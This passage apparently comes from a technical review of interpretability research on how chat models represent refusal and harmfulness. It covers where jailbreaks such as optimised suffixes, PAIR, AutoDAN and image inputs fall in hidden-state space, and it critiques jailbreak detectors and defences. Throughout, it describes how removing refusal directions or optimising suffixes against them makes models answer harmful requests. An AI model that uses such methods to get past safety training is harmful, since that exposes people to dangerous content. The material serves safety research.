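The refused side is where $f_r$ is positive, and $w_r$ is their refusal direction. The third and fourth components contribute almost nothing to it, so it lies close to the plane of their two-dimensional plots. If a safety prompt changes a query's hidden state from $h$ to $h'$, the offset cancels and the score changes by

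$$f_r(h')-f_r(h)=w_r^\top\left(g(h')-g(h)\right)$$

Zheng and colleagues report that these shifts usually had a non-zero component along the refusal direction, most visibly for harmful queries. Chance alone could produce this, since an arrow with a random direction in a plane has on average 64% of its length (2/π) along any given line. Stronger evidence is that the different safety prompts moved queries in similar directions, and that training on the score changed the models' behavior. When the researchers tuned the Llama 2 safety prompt to raise $f_r$ for harmful queries and lower it for harmless ones, compliance with AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. Their training objective also included a term for separating harmful from harmless queries, so the refusal direction may not explain the whole drop.

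The meaning of the boundary also depends on how they counted refusals. For harmful queries, they counted every reply that a safety classifier judged safe as a refusal, so an evasive or irrelevant reply would put a query on the refused side.

### One direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether one direction is enough to account for refusal. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts and subtracted the mean hidden state for the harmless prompts from the mean for the harmful ones. They did this at each layer and at each token position in the template text after the user's message, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions. They kept the candidate that did best on a separate validation set, where removing it from the hidden states had to stop refusals, adding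 it had to cause them, and the model's behaviour otherwise had to change as little as possible.

This direction was computed from averages over prompts labeled by harm, but it was chosen from the candidates by a criterion based on refusal. Chat models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests and very few ordinary harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal coincide for almost every prompt in the data, and the averages cannot show which of the two the direction follows.

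In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the chosen direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. On this account, a prompt's place in the refusal region is its coordinate $\hat r^\top h$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to unit length. The researchers regard the result as an existence proof and say their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best.

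Some of their results suggest that the direction does not account for every refusal. Llama 2 comes with a default system prompt, text placed before the conversation, that instructs it to avoid harmful content. After the researchers removed the direction from the 70-billion-parameter version, a judge counted 62.9% of its replies to harmful requests as harmful without the system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. The researchers suspect that the model could still follow the written instruction. If so, a model can refuse a request even when its hidden states have no component along the refusal direction.

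A direction can also control refusal without representing it, so its effect on refusal is not enough to show what it represents. *Representation Engineering* (2023) computed a direction for happiness from short emotional scenarios and added it to the hidden states of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model's compliance with harmful instructions rose from 0% to 100%, while adding a direction for sadness left it at 0%.

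### Several directions

A direction computed from two lists of prompts adds together every feature that distinguishes the lists. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, tried to take such a sum apart by comparing a model with itself before and after extra safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts, which cut its average score on a measure of harmful answers from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the old hidden states to the new ones:

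$$h_{\text{after}}\approx W h_{\text{before}}+b$$

If training had not changed a layer's hidden states, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W-I$ describes the change. Singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA, splits this change into perpendicular directions ordered by size. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then rose to a peak around layer 20.

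The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers, and removing the one from layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. To interpret the smaller directions, Pan and colleagues traced each one back to the training tokens that contributed most to it. At layer 14, they found one that responds to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responds to an imaginary scenario combined with a demand for a cheerful opening, as in many PAIR prompts. When they removed this direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other attacks.

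The smaller directions can strengthen or weaken the main refusal direction. In one example, the hypothetical-framing direction contributed −0.108 to the main direction at layer 25, and the ChatGPT direction contributed 0.094. The main direction at layer 14 contributed far more (0.517).

When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions together, the model refused less, yet the prompts moved away from harmless prompts along the main direction. A researcher who looked only at the main direction, and expected every answered prompt to move towards the harmless side, would have misread this case. The method also finds only what this round of training added. Llama 3.1 had already gone through safety training, so the method may miss directions the model already used for refusal.

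Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation. Their algorithm starts from a random vector and adjusts it until removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves the answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. They then looked for whole families of such vectors. Given $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$, they define a cone as every combination with non-negative weights:

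$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction between $b_1$ and $b_2$ has to pass the same tests. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often removing each one led to harmful answers. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and among the Qwen models this decline was faster in smaller ones.

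A cone in this sense is a set of directions along which a researcher can shift hidden states to change whether the model refuses. Unlike a cluster, it does not describe where hidden states lie, so a prompt cannot be inside or outside it. A plot of one refusal direction leaves out other directions that also affect refusal. A diagnosis based on that plot might miss a jailbreak that acts on those directions, because the prompt's hidden state would barely move along the plotted one.

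The number of perpendicular directions may differ from the number of separate mechanisms, because removing one direction can change another in later layers. Suppose a hidden state has a value of 4 along one direction and 1 along a perpendicular one, and the next layer adds the first value to the second, making it 5. If we remove the first direction beforehand, the second stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

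They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one doesn't change the hidden states' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) The search still found several refusal directions under this condition, though later ones tended to be weaker. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing more of these directions together led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means alone.

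Ordinary input can affect at least one of these directions. The researchers optimised suffixes to suppress it, and 36% of the attempts jailbroke the model, about the same rate as when they removed the direction by hand. This is fairly good evidence that refusal has more than one route, but weaker evidence about how many, because the researchers optimised all the directions on the same target replies.

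### Recognising harm and refusing

Most of these studies start from prompts where the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. Separating harm from refusal requires harmless requests that the model refuses or harmful ones that it answers. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused a harmless question about how to "strangle options". The hidden state for this question should lie among those for answered harmless requests if hidden states group prompts by harm, and among those for refused harmful requests if they group prompts by refusal.

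To find out, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of refused harmful prompts ($\mu_R$) and of answered harmless prompts ($\mu_A$) at each layer, and gave every other hidden state a cluster score:

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_R)-\cos(h,\mu_A)$$

A positive score assigns the prompt to the refused harmful cluster. Writing out the cosines gives

$$s(h)=\frac{h^\top}{\|h\|}\left(\frac{\mu_R}{\|\mu_R\|}-\frac{\mu_A}{\|\mu_A\|}\right)$$

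Dividing by the length of $h$ does not change the sign, so this "cluster" rule is a flat boundary through the origin. The rule assigns every prompt to one of the two clusters, even if it fits neither. The toy jailbreak scores −0.33 and counts as an answered harmless prompt, although the harmless anchors score −1.94. The researchers acknowledge that the clusters probably overlap and that zero may not be the right threshold.

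At the instruction-end position, the hard cases grouped by harm in all three models and most layers. On average, answered harmful requests scored with the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests scored with the answered harmless ones. At the template-end position, both hard cases grouped by refusal instead. This change appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. The researchers also tested the tokens in between and two tokens before the end of the instruction, but only the instruction-end position sorted both hard cases by harm in every model.

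This comparison is less well controlled for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues selected answered harmful requests separately for each position. At the instruction-end position, they could use requests that a model answered when they left out the closing template text, so the prompts may differ between the two positions. With the full template, the models refused nearly everything in the two main collections of harmful requests, so the researchers added prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of harm. Differences in topic or severity could therefore account for some of the distance between answered and refused harmful prompts, but they would not explain why refused harmless requests moved towards the harmful cluster.

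From the same data, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction-end position and a refusal direction at the template-end position, each as a difference of means. On Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. Hidden states of refused prompts had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of answered prompts had −0.14. The 0.1 is therefore low, but it is higher than chance would give, because two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero.

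The harmfulness direction also varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions separately for different categories in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those of the other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal was 0.89. A single direction therefore summarizes refusal better than it summarizes harmfulness.

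### The reply-inversion test

Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a low cosine similarity between two directions does not prove that they work separately. Zhao and colleagues' steering of ordinary prompts did not establish this for the harmfulness and refusal directions either, because both can cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction might have made the model treat the requests as harmful, or it might only have made refusal phrases more likely.

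The researchers therefore designed a task in which the two explanations predict different words. After the request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Now a model that treats a request as harmful should produce a word typical of compliance, while a model that is merely inclined to refuse should produce "No". For Qwen2, they report these effects:

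| Request | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | towards harmfulness | changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | towards refusal | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | away from harmfulness | changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | away from refusal | mostly stays "Certainly" |

Steering harmless requests away from refusal also tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if the refusal direction affects the wording of the reply and not the assessment of the request. Results were similar for Llama 3 and for other versions of the question.

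Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness vector only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal vector to every input token, including the closing template text, because adding it to the request's tokens alone had almost no effect. The opposite results could therefore be partly due to where each vector was added. Another experiment partly addresses this concern because it used the same tokens before the question for every vector. The researchers tested harmful-minus-harmless directions taken from several token positions, and the direction from the instruction-end position had the strongest effect in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

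### Successful jailbreaks on the two scales

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a jailbreak can succeed by weakening either one. Zhao and colleagues averaged the cluster score over all layers to get one number per prompt at each position. They call the number at the instruction-end position the model's belief of harmfulness and the number at the template-end position its belief of refusal, although each is only a difference between similarities. Successful suffix and template jailbreaks generally had negative refusal scores, but many still had high harmfulness scores. Some persuasion prompts had negative harmfulness scores.

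They also used the sign of the harmfulness score as a detector, with a somewhat broader set of harmful reference prompts. Its accuracy shows how often the score remained on the correct side when the model's behaviour did not:

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix jailbreaks | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Successful persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
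| Successful template jailbreaks | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

The suffix results are the most consistent. Persuasion moved the score to the harmless side for more than half of the successful prompts on Llama 2, but for only a quarter on Qwen2. Templates showed the reverse pattern. They didn't change the score's sign in either Llama model, but nearly half of the prompts were on the harmless side in Qwen2. Even without a jailbreak, the score missed about 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 answered and 45% of those that Qwen2 did.

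I would not read every percentage as a fact about what the model recognises, and here the method gives two reasons for caution.

 

In the template example that Zhao and colleagues give, the harmful request comes at the end, so the instruction-end position is the last word of the request. A high harmfulness score there is less surprising than it would be after a lot of unrelated text. A low score can also mean that a prompt is unlike the reference prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the detector flagged only 34.0% of the unsafe ones with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama 3.

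The idea that a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful goes back at least to *Representation Engineering*. The paper used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to compute a harmfulness direction for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. This direction separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, both with and without an added handwritten jailbreak or optimised suffix. That accuracy was measured over harmful and harmless instructions together, so it is not the share of successful jailbreaks that the model still represented as harmful.

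The test results give a rough lower bound on that share. In a separate test, Vicuna refused 16% of harmful instructions with the suffix, so 84% succeeded. If the accuracy test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, an error rate of 10% means that at most 20% of the harmful ones were misclassified. Even if all of those were successes, 64 of the 84 successes per 100 harmful instructions, or about three quarters, would still register as harmful. For the handwritten jailbreak, which succeeded 35% of the time, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 15 out of 35. The conclusion is therefore much safer for the suffix, assuming the two tests used comparable prompts.

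Arditi and colleagues noted that their own result contrasts with this one. When they added one optimised suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B, the hidden states' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions. Random suffixes of the same length left the similarity high. The two results are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, because a suffix can then suppress refusal and leave the representation of harm largely intact.

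Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a less uniform picture with three other attacks. They computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and plotted successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a persona prompt | present | suppressed |
| PAIR, automated rewriting | suppressed | present |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | suppressed | suppressed |

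According to the paper's summary, successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. PAIR is an exception, because its successful prompts activated the refusal direction and the model still answered. These prompts stayed inside the refusal region on the refusal axis but left it on the harmfulness axis. Either the refusal direction at layer 27 does not determine whether the model answers, or something else outweighed it.

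Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and clearly separate only in late layers. Zhao and colleagues got their strongest steering effects at layers 9 and 11 of Llama 3, a closely related model of the same size. The separation they inferred from steering may therefore differ from the one Chua and colleagues saw at layer 27.

### After the reply begins

Chua and colleagues also measured both signals in the reply. They averaged hidden states over the first 32 reply tokens and computed two reply-side directions: a harmfulness direction, which points from harmless answers to harmful ones, and a refusal direction, which points from harmful answers to refusals. Both signals were strong while the model answered DAN and PAIR prompts, even though PAIR had suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt. Answers to CodeAttack prompts showed weaker signals but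 were still distinct from harmless answers.

The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it. The harmfulness signal may also have a simpler explanation. The harmful text is by then part of the model's input, and the harmfulness direction may just respond to its subject matter. The strong refusal signal is harder to interpret. The refusal direction is constructed to give low values for harmful answers and high values for refusals, so a high value during a harmful answer suggests that it picks up something besides refusal.

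The proposed defence trains the model to activate its harmfulness and refusal signals together, in both the prompt and the reply. It reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The training also included refusals for the model to imitate, so these figures do not isolate the effect of joining the two signals.

The refusal signal is especially hard to locate in models that reason at length before they answer. In these models, the hidden state at the template-end position produces the first token of the reasoning, and the refusal or answer may come thousands of tokens later. An average over the first 32 generated tokens would cover only the opening of the reasoning. Anyone who draws a refusal region at the template-end position therefore assumes that the later reasoning will not change the outcome. The experiments described here do not test that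 assumption because they concern direct answers.

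## Where successful jailbreaks land

A plain harmful request normally lies on the refused side of a plot of hidden states. Under premise 2 of the diagnostic argument, a successful jailbreak of the same request lies outside that side. Lin and colleagues published group averages that can be used to check this for three attacks on five open models. In four of the models, successful prompts with optimised suffixes stopped near the middle, and in the fifth they moved in the opposite direction to the one the premise predicts. Three papers from 2026 place successful jailbreaks elsewhere, either among the harmful prompts, close to neither group, or in a region of their own.

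### How far the prompts moved

Lin and colleagues took the first 100 requests in AdvBench and ran three attacks on each: GCG (optimised suffixes), AutoDAN (evolved templates) and PAIR (automated rewriting, with up to 20 attempts per request). For every prompt the attacks produced, they recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last input token and projected it onto the two axes fitted to their anchors. They then measured how far each group's average lay from the two anchor centres, along the line joining them.

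For Llama 2 7B, the plain requests averaged 85.0 from the harmless centre. The attacks gave these distances:

| Attack | Failed | Succeeded | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (suffix) | 72.6 | 45.5 | 40 |
| AutoDAN (template) | 74.9 | 46.1 | 11 |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 37.5 | 28.9 | 6 |

The centres of the harmless and harmful prompts are about 90.5 apart. Successful suffix prompts were 45.5 from the harmless centre and 45.0 from the harmful one, which is about halfway between them and very slightly nearer the harmful side. They had moved towards the harmless prompts but were not among them.

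Hidden states have different scales in different models, so it helps to express each position as a share of the way from the harmful centre $c_r$ to the harmless centre $c_a$:

$$t=\frac{\big(g(h)-c_r\big)^\top e_a}{\|c_a-c_r\|}$$

Here $g(h)$ is the prompt's position in the plane and $e_a$ is the unit vector from $c_r$ to $c_a$. On this scale, the published averages become:

| Model | Plain requests | Suffix, failed | Suffix, succeeded | Rewriting, failed | Rewriting, succeeded |
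|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% | 53% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% | 48% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% | 52% | 57% | 55% |
| Vicuna 7B | 58% | −14% (one prompt) | 8% | 54% | 50% |

In the three Llama models, successes lie further along than failures of the same attack, as Lin and colleagues concluded. This holds for AutoDAN too. But some of the averages come from very few prompts. PAIR succeeded six times on each Llama 2 model, and AutoDAN succeeded once on Llama 3. The suffix results for Llama 3 come from 60 successes and 40 failures, but the gap is only three percentage points. The distances have no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether that gap exceeds the variation within each group.

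### Failures that lie beyond successes

In all five models, failed rewrites lie further along the line on average than successful suffix prompts, by a small margin in Llama 2 13B and a large one in Llama 3 and Vicuna. This rules out a single threshold for success, because every group of successes would have to average beyond it and every group of failures short of it. Diagnosing a prompt from its position on the line therefore requires knowing which attack produced it. Lin and colleagues also used the projection to strengthen two of the attacks. Failed prompts from the strengthened suffix attack averaged closer to Llama 2 7B's harmless centre (32.6) than successful prompts from the ordinary one (45.5).

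The failed rewrites may not be refusals, however, because Lin and colleagues also count off-topic replies as failures. In one of their suffix examples, a request about physically hurting people produced a list of tips for better estimation skills. Rewriting could easily cause such failures too, because the rewriting model can soften a request until little harm is left. A softened request should lie near the harmless prompts, and nothing in it should trigger a refusal from the target model.

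The line could still track refusal well if most of the 94 failed rewrites on Llama 2 7B are of this kind, but it tracks refusal badly if most are refusals. Lin and colleagues do not count the two kinds separately, so their averages are consistent with either case. Labeling each response as refused, answered off topic, or answered harmfully would show which is true.

The halfway position also depends on when the attack stops. In the main runs, GCG and AutoDAN stopped as soon as a judge detected a success. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without this rule, successful suffix prompts averaged 39% of the way on Llama 2 7B instead of 50%, and 29% on Llama 2 13B instead of 53%. The gap between successes and failures fell from 27.1 units to 13.3 on the smaller model and from 21.4 to 6.0 on the larger one.

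Lin and colleagues say that their conclusion still holds, and the order of the suffix averages in the Llama models supports this. AutoDAN provides no evidence either way, because it never succeeded on a Llama model without early stopping. But removing the stopping rule eliminated about half of the original gap on Llama 2 7B and nearly three quarters on Llama 2 13B. The rule selects prompts at the moment the reply changes, so it may exaggerate how far a typical successful prompt has moved.

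### The Gemma and Vicuna exceptions

Lin and colleagues discuss one exception to their pattern, Google's open model Gemma. In Gemma, failed rewrites lie slightly nearer the harmless centre than successful ones (33.9 against 35.9). The same is true of the suffix averages without early stopping (38.6 against 39.7). Lin and colleagues attribute the exception to Gemma's training, saying that its developers did not explicitly align it, so it does not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well.

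Their own behavioural results make this explanation doubtful. Gemma gave harmful answers to only 4.81% of AdvBench's 520 plain requests. Some of the other replies may have been harmless answers rather than refusals, but a model that could not recognise harmful requests at all would probably have answered more of them.

The evidence from hidden states also needs a correction. Lin and colleagues report that 86% of the variance lies between the anchor groups for Llama 2 7B and 8% for Gemma. The first figure covers only the two plotted components, while the second covers the whole space. A fairer comparison follows from their other numbers. The two components hold 50.43% of Llama 2's total variance, and 85.57% of that lies between the groups:

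$$0.5043\times 0.8557\approx 0.43$$

So at least 43% of the variance in Llama 2's whole space lies between the groups, against 8% in Gemma's. The difference is still large, but a model could distinguish the groups even with a share of 8%. Suppose two equal groups are four standard deviations apart in one coordinate, and 49 other coordinates contain only noise with the same standard deviation. The variance between the groups is 4 and the variance within them is 50, so the share is 4/54, or 7%. A threshold on the one useful coordinate would classify about 98% of the prompts correctly.

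Vicuna's results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than Gemma's. Lin and colleagues list its averages in an appendix and leave it out of the main discussion. Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 3.85% of plain AdvBench requests, yet the requests the suffix attack started from already lay, on average, 58% of the way to the harmless centre. The attack succeeded on 99 of 100 requests while moving the prompts back towards the harmful anchors, and the successful prompts averaged 8%. Weak safety training might explain a small or noisy movement towards the harmless centre, but not a large movement away from it.

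### Three other locations

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* plots hidden states from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at earlier layers and reports that successful jailbreaks fully occupy the harmful region by layer 15. The evidence is weak because the plots show 150 successful jailbreaks, but the main experiment produced only 4 in 30 attempts and an additional one produced 42 in 500. The paper doesn't identify the source of the rest or the token position used for the plots.

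The labels are uncertain too. The legend labels all the jailbreak points near the harmless cluster as successes, but the accompanying text connects them with the 86.7% of attacks that the model resisted. The main experiment also generated only ten tokens per reply, which is a poor basis for labeling a reply a success. One reply that counted as a success began by describing the model as responsible and ethical, though according to the paper, longer versions of such replies continue with technical content.

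Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, measured suffix prompts on Llama 3 8B against a refusal direction, computed as the difference of means between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At layer 18, the suffix prompts lay near zero, between the two ordinary groups. By layer 32, the last one, they had moved towards the harmful prompts. (The plots give harmless prompts positive values and harmful ones negative values, the reverse of what the paper's formula implies, but the suffix prompts lie between the groups either way.)

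The position at layer 18 is partly a result of the method, because Derya and Sunar optimised suffixes against the refusal direction at that layer. The later movement towards the harmful group is more informative, since the main version of the search had no target at layer 32.

To test whether the suffix prompts belonged to either ordinary group, Derya and Sunar described each prompt by 15 numbers. These are the cosine similarities with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 and at each of the last five tokens. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to a group's own spread:

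$$d(x)=\sqrt{\big(f(x)-\mu\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of 15 numbers for a prompt, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those numbers across one group of ordinary prompts. With a single number, the distance would be how many standard deviations the prompt is from the group's mean. Derya and Sunar kept the smaller of each prompt's distances to the harmless and harmful groups. The median was 2.7 for both kinds of ordinary prompt and 7.1 for the suffix prompts. A threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts flagged all 164 suffix prompts.

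The same threshold gave different results for other attacks, each tested with 50 prompts. It flagged every prompt in Zulu or in Base64, an encoding that writes text as a string of letters and digits. It also flagged 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. The other 42% of PAIR prompts looked like members of an ordinary group, and Derya and Sunar say that PAIR prompts lie close to the harmless group. That agrees with Lin and colleagues' averages for Llama 3, where rewrites are the furthest along the line. Derya and Sunar do not split these rates by whether the jailbreak succeeded.

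*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Adding even a blank image to a harmful request can jailbreak such a model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, doing so raised the jailbreak success rate on one collection of requests by 28%. The study kept the text explicitly harmful so that the added image was the only change. Earlier work had attributed such failures to the model losing its ability to recognise harm, but it used inputs that put the harmful content in the image and reworded the text.

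In the paper's PCA plot of LLaVA's layer 19, jailbroken inputs fall with refused inputs on the first component, which separates harmful from harmless inputs, but apart from them on the second. Linear probes distinguished harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs almost perfectly in middle and deep layers. Many jailbroken replies also included warnings about risk or illegality. The paper concludes that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

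It also measures what the image itself does. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state with the image, $h(x')$ the hidden state for the same text without it, and $d$ the unit vector from the average refused input to the average jailbroken one. The normalised shift is

$$\tilde s=\frac{\big(h(x)-h(x')\big)^\top d}{\|h(x)-h(x')\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the shift caused by the image and the jailbreak direction tended to exceed 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and to stay below 0.1 for harmless ones. At 0.3, the jailbreak direction accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the shift's squared length. The rest lies in other directions, so a plot of the total shift would mostly show those.

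### Layer, position and anchors

The four studies differ in almost everything that determines a picture:

| Study | Model and layer | Token position | Comparison prompts | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | five text models, final layer | last input token | matched "How to" questions | near the middle for suffixes in four models, further along for most rewrites |
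| *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* | Llama 2 7B, layers 5, 10 and 15 | not given | harmful and harmless requests | between the groups at first, with the harmful one by layer 15 |
| Derya and Sunar | Llama 3 8B, layers 18, 25 and 32 | last five tokens | two unrelated collections | suffix prompts near neither group, then towards the harmful one |
| *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* | LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 19 | last token | harmless and refused inputs with images | a group of their own |

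The difference in layers could explain much of the conflict over Llama 2. Layer 15 is in the middle of the 32-layer model, while Lin and colleagues used states from the final layer. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2's states at the end of the template group prompts by whether the model refuses them, but only in later layers. A successful jailbreak could therefore lie near other harmful requests at layer 15 and move away from them before the final layer.

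Token position may add to the difference. All four successful prompts in the attribution-graph experiment began with a harmless topic and moved on to the harmful request. A hidden state read at the end of such a prompt comes soon after the harmful words, while in a suffix prompt a string of odd tokens separates the harmful words from the end.

Derya and Sunar read the final layer of Llama 3, as did Lin and colleagues, so the choice of layer cannot explain why their findings differ. But the results are closer than the descriptions suggest, because one paper emphasises where the prompts came from and the other where they ended up. Lin and colleagues' successful suffix prompts lay 39.4 from the harmless centre and 35.9 from the harmful one, so they too were nearer the harmful side.

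The anchors probably account for some of the remaining gap. Derya and Sunar took harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and harmful ones from HarmBench, so the two groups can differ in topic and phrasing as well as harm. Lin and colleagues matched their anchors but attacked requests from another collection. On Llama 3, this change of request set moved the average plain request 28% of the way to the harmless centre, although the model gave harmful answers to only 1.35% of plain AdvBench requests.

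Pooling failed jailbreaks with successful ones can reverse the apparent result. Taken together, Lin and colleagues' 100 suffix prompts for Llama 2 7B lie at an average distance of 61.8 from the harmless centre and 28.7 from the harmful one. Plotted in a single colour, they would appear as a group near the harmful prompts, as the jailbreaks do in Qian and colleagues' plot of the same model.

The separate region in LLaVA is harder to compare with the text-only results because an image changes the hidden state in ways that no text suffix does. Lin and colleagues' axes also cannot show a region that lies off the plane of their anchors, so their halfway point could be an actual midpoint or the projection of a distant group. Measuring distances in the full space would show which it is.

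### Does the picture only restate the outcome?

A successful jailbreak might resemble harmless prompts simply because the model is about to answer both. The model scores the possible first tokens of the reply from the final layer's hidden state at the template-end position. If $n(h)$ is that state after the final normalisation and $w_v$ the weight vector for token $v$, the lead of an answering token $a$, such as "Sure", over a refusing token $r$, such as "Sorry", is

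$$z_a-z_r=(w_a-w_r)^\top n(h)$$

Lin and colleagues had the models always choose the highest-scoring token, so a reply can open with $a$ only if this lead is positive. In the simplest case, the lead is also positive for harmless anchors and negative for harmful ones. A successful jailbreak must then have a positive lead, like the harmless anchors, whether it disguised the harm, weakened the refusal or worked in some other way. The plot would show that the model is about to answer, which is also clear from the reply.

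This argument depends on where Lin and colleagues read the hidden state. Their wording is ambiguous, but they follow Zheng and colleagues, who read it at the template-end position, according to Zhao and colleagues. The argument would not apply in this form at the instruction-end position, because the next token there is part of the fixed template and is the same for every prompt.

Zhao and colleagues' results support the objection. At the template-end position, the harmful requests that a model answered fell in the same group as the harmless ones it answered, even when no jailbreak was used. Finding a jailbreak in that group is therefore not evidence of why it is there.

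The objection explains only part of the results, because a prompt's lead can rise without the prompt moving towards the harmless centre. For example, if the first of two coordinates is the lead, the shifts (1, 5) and (1, −5) both raise it by 1, but their dot product is −24, so they point in largely opposite directions. Vicuna's suffix prompts may be a real example, since they succeeded while moving towards the harmful centre. How much the objection explains in a given model depends on the angle between $w_a-w_r$ and the line that joins the anchor centres, an angle that anyone with the model's weights can compute.

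On Llama 2 7B, failed rewrites average 59% of the way to the harmless centre. If position on the line depended only on the outcome, refused rewrites would lie with other refused prompts. Either many of the failed rewrites received off-topic answers instead of refusals, as the objection implies, or the line reflects something besides the outcome.

A test with paraphrases gives mixed evidence. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 100 prompts from each of the two strengthened attacks on Llama 2 7B. Successes fell from 75 to 5 for the suffix attack and from 13 to 1 for AutoDAN. They then measured how much of the variance lay between the original and paraphrased versions:

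| Prompts | In the two plotted components | In the other components |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix, success became failure | 54% | 12% |
| Suffix, failed both times | 48% | 11% |
| AutoDAN, success became failure | 4% | 13% |

Lin and colleagues take the first row as evidence that paraphrasing changes the harmfulness the model perceives and leaves other meaning mostly intact. But movement in the plotted plane was neither specific to a change in outcome nor necessary for one. Suffix prompts that failed both times moved almost as much as the prompts in the first row, and AutoDAN prompts stopped succeeding with hardly any movement. The suffix result, in the middle row, is less certain than the AutoDAN result, because prompts counted as "failed" both times could have gone from getting an off-topic answer to getting a refusal.

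Readings at the instruction-end position largely avoid the objection that they only restate the outcome, because the model has not yet reached the point where it computes the reply. Derya and Sunar's final-layer result is also hard to explain this way. Their main search stopped only when the reply was no longer a refusal. If layer 32, the final layer, only restated that outcome, the suffix prompts should have moved away from the harmful group there, but they moved towards it.

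Changing a hidden state and checking the reply tests whether the state affects refusal, which comparing hidden states alone does not. In LLaVA, adding a vector along the jailbreak direction turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of previously refused inputs into jailbreaks. This shows that the direction can affect refusal. But because the vector is an average difference between refused and jailbroken inputs, the result doesn't show that every image works through that direction.

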